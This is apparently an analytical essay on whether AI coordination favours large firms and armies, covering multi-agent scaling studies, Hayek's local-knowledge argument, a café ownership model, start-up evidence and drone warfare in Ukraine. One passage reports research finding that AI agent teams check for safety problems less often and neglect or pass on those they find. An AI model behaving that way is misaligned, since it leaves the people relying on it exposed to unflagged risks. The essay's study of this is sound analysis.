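Coordinators are a more extreme case. In the example they score 1 at both coding and writing, which makes them the least competent workers in the economy, but their coordination is 0.97 against 0.75 for everyone else. Adding one to the team of six raises its output from about 83 to 91. A test that measured each worker separately would miss this contribution, and benchmarks for AI models have the same weakness.

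The human team's advantage may not last, because it depends on the model's assumption that every AI worker is identical. A developer could train one version to code and another to write, and combine them as a firm combines people. Dai expects that copies of an AGI could specialise while still sharing one aim, which people with different backgrounds find harder. An AI could also become better than any combination of people. Some people might still have jobs if they cost less than the compute, but skill at assembling a good human team would no longer decide which firm won.

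### The size of the market

A giant firm also needs enough customers. Imas and colleagues compare a large market, where buyers will take any quantity at a fixed price, with a small one, where the price falls to zero at 200 units. In the large market, supercooperative AI leads to a single giant firm. In the small one, ten AI workers with a competence of 5 and y at 1.1 could make about 312 units, so a firm would need fewer than ten. Human and mixed firms can survive there because the market is too small for the AI firm to use its advantage.

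The number of AI workers in a firm can therefore rise and then fall as AI improves. Once coordination passes the threshold, firms expand to serve the whole market, but further improvement lets them do so with fewer workers. A firm with few workers could still dominate its industry, so workforce size becomes a poor guide to how concentrated the economy is.

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios are "not empirical forecasts". They expect regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent one firm from taking over in practice. The model also leaves out who owns the firms. An economy of thousands of seven-worker firms would look competitive even if a few investors owned all of them.

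### Whether adding agents helps

Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026) comes closest to measuring y for current AI. According to Imas and colleagues, Ord found that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one. Adding agents also brought only about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

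These figures are well below the threshold of 1, but they leave out speed, which is a major reason for using many agents at once. They also don't show that AI coordinates worse than people, because the model's 0.75 for human specialists is only an example. AI organisations could outgrow human ones without reaching 1 if they lost less with size than human organisations do.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, with six experts classifying what went wrong. Depending on the system, between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed. Only about a third of the failures arose between agents, although Imas and colleagues present the failure rates as evidence of poor coordination. Many of the other failures came from poor instructions or inadequate checking of results. The rates also do not show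 that teams are worse than single agents, which might have failed at the same tasks.

Most of these systems used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, which are now far behind the best models. Redesigning a system while keeping the same model improved its results by up to 15.6%. The failures therefore seem to result more from the models and designs of the time than from any lasting limit.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with small teams, giving both the same tools and the same total computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, using four team designs. In one design, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined the two. The table shows how the best and worst designs changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

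| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could study regulation and the news while others read company filings or assessed a firm's operations, and a coordinator then combined the results. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. The agents'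 messages to each other took up computing budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, teams should therefore become less useful for any given task, though people will also set AI harder tasks. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 of each.

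Imas and colleagues repeat Kim and colleagues' finding that teams without coordination amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but that figure was estimated from records of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many failures as single agents.

### Limits that training may not remove

Some of the losses in Minecraft came from foolish ways of dividing the work, which better training could presumably prevent. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, even perfectly cooperative agents have to wait for each other. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computers, to this problem. Let F be the share of the work that agents can do at the same time, N the number of agents, and E the fraction of their effort left after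 the cost of organising them. The team is faster than one agent by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − F) + F/(N × E)]

Suppose agents can share 80% of a code review and lose 20% of their effort to organisation. Two agents finish 1.43 times as fast as one, eight finish 3.08 times as fast, and sixteen 3.81 times. Adding more agents can never make the review more than five times as fast, because the other 20% of the work has to be done in sequence.

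This limit is lasting, but it applies to people too, and to each task separately. A large company can review a thousand programs at once even if it cannot review any one of them much faster. The limit therefore protects a smaller competitor mainly in races to finish a single piece of work, such as a new drug or a better AI model.

Attention may also remain a constraint. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) develops a theory in which a central agent has to read reports from all the others. Together, the reports must fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words) and each report takes 2,000, the central agent can read 500 reports. Beyond that point, adding agents can make useful information harder to find. This is close to Lucas's account of the human manager, except that a developer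 can enlarge a context window. A firm can also add layers of management, but in this theory further layers eventually add little.

Better handling of long contexts could also make teams of AI agents less necessary. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two sets of reasoning problems. With equal compute, a single agent was nearly always the best option or tied with the best. It was weaker on long contexts, where models find it harder to separate relevant information from the rest. If developers fix that, one agent could do work that now needs several, which would remove some coordination problems.

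Experiments that hold compute constant test whether teams of agents are efficient, but not whether a company with more compute gets more done, which is what matters when companies with unequal resources compete. A second agent that adds only half as much as the first is a poor use of a fixed budget, but it still helps a company that can afford both.

### The largest teams so far

Good organisation can already make up for a weaker model. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes experiments that divided 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, into teams of different sizes while keeping the total budget the same. Medium-sized teams did better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. This supports Hanson's idea of splitting a large workforce into divisions.

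Teams also kept improving for longer than separate agents did as agents were added. The first 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 would bring. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score in teams, but 0.64% when the agents worked separately.

At equal cost, teams of ten copies of the small Qwen model overtook agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because its cost includes only computing time, while the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol is based on OpenAI's prices, which presumably include a profit. Even so, a competitor without access to the best model may be able to compensate by organising a cheaper one well.

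*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with rewards for group performance, reports that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but the gains shrank as teams grew. A much larger OpenAI group, with about ten thousand agents working at once, solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

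The Navier-Stokes proof shows that very large groups of agents can take part in the most difficult work, but not that they can organise themselves. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the other agents added. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

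Brown attributes this to training. When developers train agents together, the agents easily settle into working separately, because that is simpler to learn than dividing up the work. Developers could reward the whole group, but that can make it hard to tell how much each agent's actions contributed. This is a practical problem in machine learning, and the evidence does not suggest that it is permanent.

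### Who takes responsibility

Members of a team can share an aim and still fail to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) shows this in its study of why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than the same agents do alone. The agents had each been trained to behave well and were working together on software and consulting tasks. In teams, they checked for problems less often and were more likely to ignore the ones they found or leave them to someone else. Social psychologists have long observed something similar in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

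The experiments measured safety rather than output, but an agent that leaves a safety problem to its colleagues may well do the same with a faulty part or a wrong figure in the accounts. Dai's argument treats conflicting values as the main source of waste. That does not explain this behaviour, because the agents had no rival careers or private interests to protect.

Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Group discussion and criticism of each other's work did not reliably help. The practices that worked are ordinary management, and an AI firm could copy them into every team at almost no cost. The weakness is therefore unlikely to limit the growth of AI organisations for long. But firms have to discover the remedy before they can copy it, and those that find it first will get more out of the same agents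 and compute until their rivals find it too.

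## Whether local knowledge still favours decentralised competitors

An organisation whose members all work loyally towards one aim can still make bad decisions if the people in charge lack information. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought anyone who tried to run a whole economy from the centre would have this problem. If large companies have it too, small competitors have an advantage that better coordination would not remove.

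### Hayek's argument

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) responded to socialist economists who believed a planning board could direct an entire economy. Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might have all the scientific knowledge it needed. But he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may know which steamers are sailing half empty, for example, or a factory worker may know that a machine is standing idle.

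Such knowledge is hard to send to a central office. Statistics treat similar items as identical even when their differences matter for a particular decision. The facts also keep changing, and Hayek believed that economic problems arise only because of change. He concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

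A count of a competitor's resources leaves out its local knowledge. A chain with 100 cafés may have 100 times the ovens and money of an independent café, but the independent owner may be the only one who knows that the office across the street is about to close. In the contest function, this knowledge is part of q, which is how well a competitor uses its resources.

Hayek argued that people with local knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it, but a large chain can let its local managers make them. Local knowledge therefore favours small competitors only if an employed manager has less reason than an owner to acquire it and use it well.

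### Who should own the cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this problem with a headquarters and two local managers, using a café chain as an example. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat and who can supply it. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance everything worth learning. The managers and headquarters later divide the profit according to how much each adds, so a manager who could do well alone can claim a larger share.

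Suppose first that a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Each café is then productive only with its own manager's knowledge, so headquarters gains nothing by owning it. A manager who owns her café can keep running it even if she falls out with headquarters, which gives her more reason to learn about the neighbourhood. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the managers should own the cafés.

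Now suppose that AI records what each manager knows. Headquarters can then own the knowledge as well as the cafés and make decisions for both cafés together. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

The coordination multiplier, λ, is the value of a little extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés, divided by its value when only one café is involved. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the one-café value that a manager could obtain without headquarters if she owned her café. If α is 1, she would lose nothing by working without headquarters.

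The condition comes from comparing the manager's incentives as an owner and as an employee. Suppose a little extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and one café. The Shapley value divides the profit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the group could form. The weight is 1/6 for the manager working only with headquarters, 1/2 for her working alone, and 1/3 for all three working together. The last case is the same whoever owns the cafés. The first two together give her a reward of 1/6 + α/2 as an owner and λ/6 as an employee.

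With α at 0.2, the owner's reward is about 0.267. The employed manager's reward is higher only if λ is above 1.6, meaning that joint direction makes effort over 60% more valuable. Central ownership is then better, but it may also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' own work is important enough, because headquarters always has more incentive to invest when it owns the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N cafés when headquarters can process information about only K of them. The condition becomes:

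λ > (N/K) × [1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)]

| Cafés in the chain | Cafés headquarters can follow | λ needed, with α at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 |

Better information processing therefore makes a very large difference in the model. The exact figures depend on the strong assumption that every café gains equally from joint direction, no matter how many take part.

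### What AI can record

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes local knowledge transferable. It can turn paper records into searchable data, learn skills by observing people at work, and find patterns that no person would notice. Once, only a shopkeeper might have known that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from sales data.

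Some knowledge is harder to capture. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She reacts to his posture, his way of speaking and his behaviour at earlier meetings, but could not list these clues. The essay argues that more processing power would not help, because someone has already decided what the training data should include. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines also cited Hayek in arguing against centralised intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026).

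The bank manager's inability to explain her judgement is a weak objection, because a bank's AI would only need to predict which borrowers will repay. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory alone could not teach, and some cars now drive themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig identify a more serious difficulty with rare situations, which leave little data to learn from. They expect this difficulty to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

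Recorded knowledge also goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that in fields such as medicine, law and software, the cost of continually rewriting internal systems grows faster than the firm does. AI would then make firms larger where knowledge is stable and favour smaller ones where it changes quickly. This is plausible for now, but the cost could fall sharply if AI did the rewriting.

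### Knowledge that moves the other way

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb objects that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy. He notes that a franchise's head office often knows most about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock control that once required a large company.

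In the café model, this would raise local autonomy, α. If AI increased α from 0.2 to 0.8, the λ needed for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers logistics and payments without owning their businesses. Some of the gains from coordination may therefore not require central ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could spread to local owners, but think central ownership would still be better where the businesses depend heavily on each other. Who is right depends on the sizes of λ and α, which neither side estimates for a real industry.

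Full automation would weaken the small owner's position in another way. In the model, managers should own their cafés because ownership motivates them to learn. A loyal AI manager would presumably learn just as much whoever owned the café. The chain could put one in every café, let it act on local information, and keep all the profits.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why a fully automated economy might still decentralise decisions, but most of these reasons do not require decentralised ownership. For example, signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there must make some decisions itself, but an organisation on Earth can still own it. After full automation, local knowledge would still favour decentralised decisions, but it is much less clear that it would favour small competitors.

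### Concentration before ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of their evidence comes from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

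The share of American retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about one half in 1977 to one third in 2007. Across the private sector, the share held by the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These trends fit the predictions but began long before AI could learn a manager's unwritten knowledge. They may also have other causes, such as investors buying and merging small local businesses. At most, they show that earlier computers helped large chains.

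*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on AI, using employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists American public companies had from 2010 to 2018. Each standard deviation of extra investment in AI was associated with 19.5% more growth in sales. This relationship was much stronger among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

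Babina and colleagues suggest that large firms benefited more because they had more data. The growth came from new products, with no measurable change in sales per worker or total factor productivity. These findings support the prediction about concentration but not the café model's explanation for it, since better central control of existing operations should have made firms more efficient.

### Small firms since ChatGPT

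Before 2022, a company usually needed its own specialists and data to benefit much from AI. Since then, even very small companies have been able to pay for general-purpose models by usage, and the evidence on new firms from this period differs considerably from earlier evidence.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 94,789 American start-ups founded before ChatGPT's release. Those whose work was most exposed to AI cut staff but were more likely to reach high sales. In the states and industries most exposed to AI, the number of new start-ups rose by 6% and the average start-up shrank by 4%. Venture capital firms that had focused on these markets made 7% more investments, and their initial investments were 12% smaller.

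Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found a similar pattern in China. They divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compared cells that had produced AI patents before 2020 with cells in the same city that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with patents gained about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, equal to 6% of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, while fewer large firms entered. More of the founders were also new to business.

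Human capital also mattered here. Cells with many patents in other fields saw no comparable increase, so cheap AI seems to have helped most where people already understood the technology. Cai and colleagues call AI a "pro-competitive force", but their data cover only new firms entering the market. Thousands of tiny firms can open while the largest gain market share, and many new firms soon fail.

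Large companies are also adopting AI quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that the largest 5% of American public companies in each industry, by revenue, were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. Among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. The comparison leaves out private companies, many of which use cheaper versions of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or expand a business. This figure shows wide access to AI but not whether these businesses did better.

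So far, cheap AI has made new firms smaller, contrary to the first prediction. That could reverse once AI coordinates well enough, as in the model by Imas and colleagues. The new studies offer little evidence on concentration and even less on managers' freedom. However, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, so head office does not control all of its use.

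### Knowledge that does not yet exist

Even perfect records describe only the past. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it succeeded. Customers could not have told a planner that they wanted one, because the product helped create the demand. Hayek similarly thought that competition generates knowledge nobody had before.

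This is a good argument against a single planner for the whole economy, but a weaker one in favour of small firms. Sony was already a large company, and large companies can afford more experiments. If each new product has a 5% chance of success, a firm that can pay for ten attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success, and a firm that can pay for a hundred has a 99% chance.

That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Colleagues at Sony opposed the Walkman, and a hundred copies of one AI manager might all reject the same good idea. A hundred separate owners are more likely to disagree, so one may try it. A large company could imitate this by using different AI models and giving each its own budget, but someone at the top would have to keep paying for projects that looked foolish.

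When separate owners try different things, the economy also benefits more than any one of them does. Most new ventures fail, and a larger rival can copy the few that succeed. Unless a patent or loyal customers protect it, a small firm keeps its advantage only until a rival copies its product. AI that could quickly work out how a product was made would let rivals copy it sooner.

A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that these arguments rule out total central planning but not an economy much more centralised than today's. Several giant companies could still experiment and compete with each other after most small firms had disappeared.

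### People who hide or distort what they know

Hayek said that others could use a person's local knowledge only if they left the decisions to that person or had his "active coöperation". The café model assumes that AI can record the manager's knowledge whether or not she cooperates. But a manager who expects to lose her café or job once the system has learned enough could leave things out of her reports or make deals in person.

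The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests that workers with unwritten knowledge of how a business operates may benefit from automation, because AI needs what they know. They would lose this benefit by teaching the AI everything, so they can gain by withholding some of their knowledge. Organisational capacity therefore still matters during partial automation, because a company whose workers trust it may learn more from them than a richer company whose workers do not.

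Full automation would remove most of this problem inside the company, because an AI manager could record everything it learned from its first day and would have no career to protect. But customers, suppliers and rivals would still have reasons to hide or distort information. Human Progress argues that under central planning people hoard goods or trade privately, which makes the planner's data unreliable. Its argument is about governments, whose orders are harder to escape than a company's, but customers also change their behaviour if they learn that a shop raises prices for loyal buyers.

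Rivals can use AI to corrupt the data too. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) finds that firms' behaviour is consistent with their using generative AI to target competitors in reviews. A chain that chose its menus from online reviews could end up relying on reviews its rivals had made up. An independent owner who talks to customers every day would be harder to fool, but so would a chain with an AI manager in each café.

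A small competitor could also keep accurate records and refuse to share them. A chain's systems can learn from its own cafés, but to learn from an independent café's private records, the chain would have to buy the café or persuade the owner to sell the data. The records make the café more attractive to buy, because the knowledge stays with the business after the owner leaves. A knowledgeable owner might then get a good price, but the chain would have bought the local knowledge.

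## What automated forces change in war

A business rival may post false reviews, but in war each side constantly deceives the other and also destroys its equipment. How much human skill would matter in war depends on how much the machines do alone. A pilot steers a remotely piloted drone through its camera, while an autonomous drone finds and attacks targets without a pilot. Drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine, but pilots still steer most of them, so the war there is evidence about partial automation.

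### Training, courage and command

Automation would probably change training the most. A fighter pilot needs years of it, and an air force loses the whole investment if she dies. An autonomous aircraft gets its skill from software, which the air force can copy to every other aircraft of the same type.

Suppose an army has 100 drone crews. The best ten succeed on 50% of their flights and the other ninety on 10%, so the average is 14%. If software as good as the best crews flew every drone, the average would rise to 50%, and the army would have as many successful flights as if it had more than tripled its drones and crews. The first army to do this would have a large advantage. Once the enemy's software was equally good, the two sides would be equally skilled, and the number of drones each had would matter more.

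Researchers at the RAND Corporation think an air force could treat autonomous aircraft like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. That may be optimistic, because UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes a war in which a stockpile several years old would probably be obsolete. Much of the skill that pilots now provide would have to come from the people or AI systems that keep the software and equipment up to date.

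Automated forces do not need courage. Fear of bombing had probably kept many Iraqi crews out of their tanks at the Battle of 73 Easting, whereas autonomous tanks would have been ready to fight. But software that positioned tanks as badly as the Iraqis did would have repeated the mistake in every unit that used it.

Cohesion depends partly on loyalty and partly on coordination. Lyall describes soldiers deserting because their government mistreats their ethnic group. Replacing soldiers with machines would largely remove this problem from the fighting force, though it could remain among the technicians and factory workers who supply the machines. Coordination would depend on software and communications, both of which an enemy can attack. Identical machines may also share a weakness that lets an enemy make them all fail at once, which is rarely possible with human soldiers.

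Programmers could build initiative into the machines, but commanders would decide how much of it to allow. Many armies use mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units choose how to achieve them. The RAND researchers expect this to continue under AI, because units at the front and headquarters will still each know things the other does not. This is Hayek's argument again. As with the cafés, it supports decentralised decisions but does not favour the smaller side.

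Command would probably stay with people the longest. Someone has to decide what the war is for, what losses are acceptable and when to stop.

### Numbers against quality

Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives the basic case for numbers. Horse archers trained all their lives, but a farmer could learn to use a gun in two weeks. Smith expects autonomous drones to replace infantry for a similar reason, as drones keep getting cheaper while soldiers get more expensive because wages rise and societies place more value on each life. He thinks that if missiles can also destroy any large vehicle cheaply, the front may stop moving, and the only way to win will be to make more drones than the enemy. He believes China could now out-produce the rest of the world.

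Smith is less sure about that last step, because lasers might shoot down drones so cheaply that tanks and ships could advance again. His history also gives organisation a large role. The Xiongnu, an earlier steppe people, had most of the Mongols' bow and stirrup technology about a thousand years before them. According to Smith, steppe armies could conquer large settled civilisations like China only after Genghis Khan introduced reforms such as promotion by merit. He expects knowledge of how to use AI to be decisive in future wars, which is different from saying that production will be.

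Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026) examined how AI might affect the balance between quantity and quality in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog describes their example of numbers prevailing, in which 300 advanced autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper ones and each advanced fighter is nine times as effective as a cheap one. Under Lanchester's square law, the advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force has 950², or 902,500. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

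The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The researchers suggest this is about as large as a quality advantage can get against a sophisticated opponent. It can be far larger against a less competent one, as the Iraqi losses at 73 Easting show.

Even before AI, a larger force could beat a better one, but the larger force usually cost more. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about a third less than 300 J-20s. The saving would shrink if the other side also removed its pilots and the ejection seats and life support they need.

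The result also depends on the square law. If the aircraft could fight only one against one, the linear law would apply, and the advanced force would win with a strength of 2,700 against 950. Even if the side with cheaper aircraft spent the price of 300 J-20s, it would have only 1,410 aircraft and would still lose. Real air combat probably lies between the two laws, and fast aircraft can also refuse to fight, which neither law accounts for.

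RAND's example is about how to spend a given budget. A small country that bought cheap drones might defeat a richer one that kept buying a few expensive aircraft. If both spent their money equally well, the richer country would have more of everything, and the square law would magnify its advantage.

### Cheap precise weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, explain why the United States had a near monopoly on long-range precision strikes for decades. Such strikes were very expensive and required surveillance, aircraft or submarines, and guided weapons to work together. They also needed highly trained people and suitable methods, which many countries lacked the organisation to develop.

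Cheaper manufacturing, commercial satellites and better software have lowered these barriers. Iran lacks a modern air force but makes attack drones, and Russia has used thousands of them. Yemen's Houthi movement has used Iranian drones and its own versions against shipping in the Red Sea. Ukraine became a leading drone producer although its economy ranks about 57th in the world.

Cheap drones can be worth using even when most of them fail. Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones at $30,000 each, and two get through. The attack costs $600,000. If the defender shoots down the other 18 with one $1 million missile each, the defence costs $18 million. A defender that has to do this every night may run out of missiles.

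But this advantage may not last. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Ukraine now has interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each, according to the foundation that funds them. Eighteen interceptors would cost under $36,000, far less than the attacking drones.

Horowitz and Schwartz recommend buying both cheap weapons, to overwhelm an enemy's defences, and stealthy aircraft and submarines. Few countries can afford both. Cheap precise weapons make it easier for a weak country to hurt a strong one, and perhaps to stop an invasion, but a rich country can buy them too. Smith's view that production decides wars is most plausible when both sides have similar drones and neither can break through.

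### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has expanded drone production rapidly. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, which pilots fly using live video. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts the figure for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. Powers reports that by October, the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The ministry partly credited foreign support, so Ukraine's scale in this war depends in part on its allies' money.

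The Ukrainian military says its drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). This is one side's count of its enemy's losses and may well be too high. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, told reporters in February that drones provided about 60% of firepower at the front, UNITED24 Media reported. In September a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones accounted for 95% of strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Firepower and strikes are different measures, so both figures could be right.

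The number of people available still limits how many drones an army can use. Jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, so both sides have turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable is useful mainly because a pilot still flies the drone. Russia has had trouble finding enough people for its drone forces. By June it had recruited only 14,500 on contract, about a fifth of its target, according to Ukrainian figures in ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026).

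Drone pilots need courage too, because remote piloting has changed who is in danger but has not removed the danger. Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who observed that casualties in the Ukrainian army had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and other supporting troops.

Several figures suggest that some drone units perform far better than others, though none comes from a controlled comparison. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have 2.5% of the country's military personnel but account for 35% of the targets hit, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. Their share of hits is 14 times their share of personnel, but this ratio doesn't measure skill alone, because military personnel also include cooks, medics and clerks, whose jobs don't involve attacking targets. DroneXL (2026) reports that one unit, Madyar's Birds, claims a sixth of all Russian losses.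 Ukraine gives drone units points for kills, so they have an incentive to claim as many as they can.

In *Fighting for Survival*, blogger Austin Vernon estimates that the best units and drones perform almost ten times as well as the worst. His figure combines differences in crews and equipment. Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. If that is even roughly right, training a weak crew may achieve more than giving it better drones.

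Part of a drone pilot's apparent skill comes from the organisation behind the pilot. Robert Brovdi, commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, tells visiting American generals that "the best drone is an ecosystem", because many people have to do their work before one pilot can hit anything. Better coordination can also speed up a unit's response without better drones. ArmyInform reports that one Ukrainian corps responded faster after it set up dedicated coordination, and that the army is using it as a model for other units.

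Comparisons between the Russian and Ukrainian armies cannot separate the effects of organisation from those of drone numbers. In January, Syrskyi said that the two sides were using roughly equal numbers of drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). By June he put Ukraine's advantage in FPV drones at 1.5 to 1. UNITED24 Media reported that Pavlo Palisa, a Ukrainian official, put the advantage in strike drones at 1.3 to 1 and said that the two sides' drones were of equal quality. Ukraine's results in 2026 may therefore owe as much to having more drones as to using them better.

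The two armies also copy each other quickly. Russia adopted cable-guided drones on a large scale in 2024, which surprised Ukraine, and Ukraine has been catching up since. razomua.media's *Ukrainian Armed Forces Use FPV-Drones More Effectively Than Russia* reports that Brovdi has said Russia is copying how Ukraine organises its drone units. *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*, from the same site, argues that a country with enough money can copy such a model in months, and that Ukraine's remaining advantage at the front depends on how well it trains particular crews.

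War may speed up copying, because an army that refuses to learn loses people every day, while General Motors could put off learning from Toyota for years. But copying a chart of units and brigades is easier than making them work well, and the evidence shows only that Russia has copied the chart. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) predicts that the winner will be whichever side is faster at turning combat experience into changes across its whole force. Automation would make this easier, since an army could send new software to every drone at once, but someone would still have to notice what needed changing.

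### Judgement, data and institutions

Some scholars think AI will make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape on a ship's radar is a bomber or an airliner. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

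Suppose an AI system estimates an 85% chance that an aircraft is a bomber rather than an airliner. One captain thinks that shooting down an airliner would be nine times as bad as stopping a bomber would be good, so he should fire only if the chance is above 90%. Another thinks it would be only three times as bad, so he should fire if the chance is above 75%. Given the same prediction, the first captain holds fire and the second shoots.

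As AI makes prediction easier, armies will use more of it. Each prediction needs good data and someone to decide what to do about it, so demand for both will rise. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies relying more on AI will depend more on people who can provide judgement, and that good data and clear judgement may be hard to find in war.

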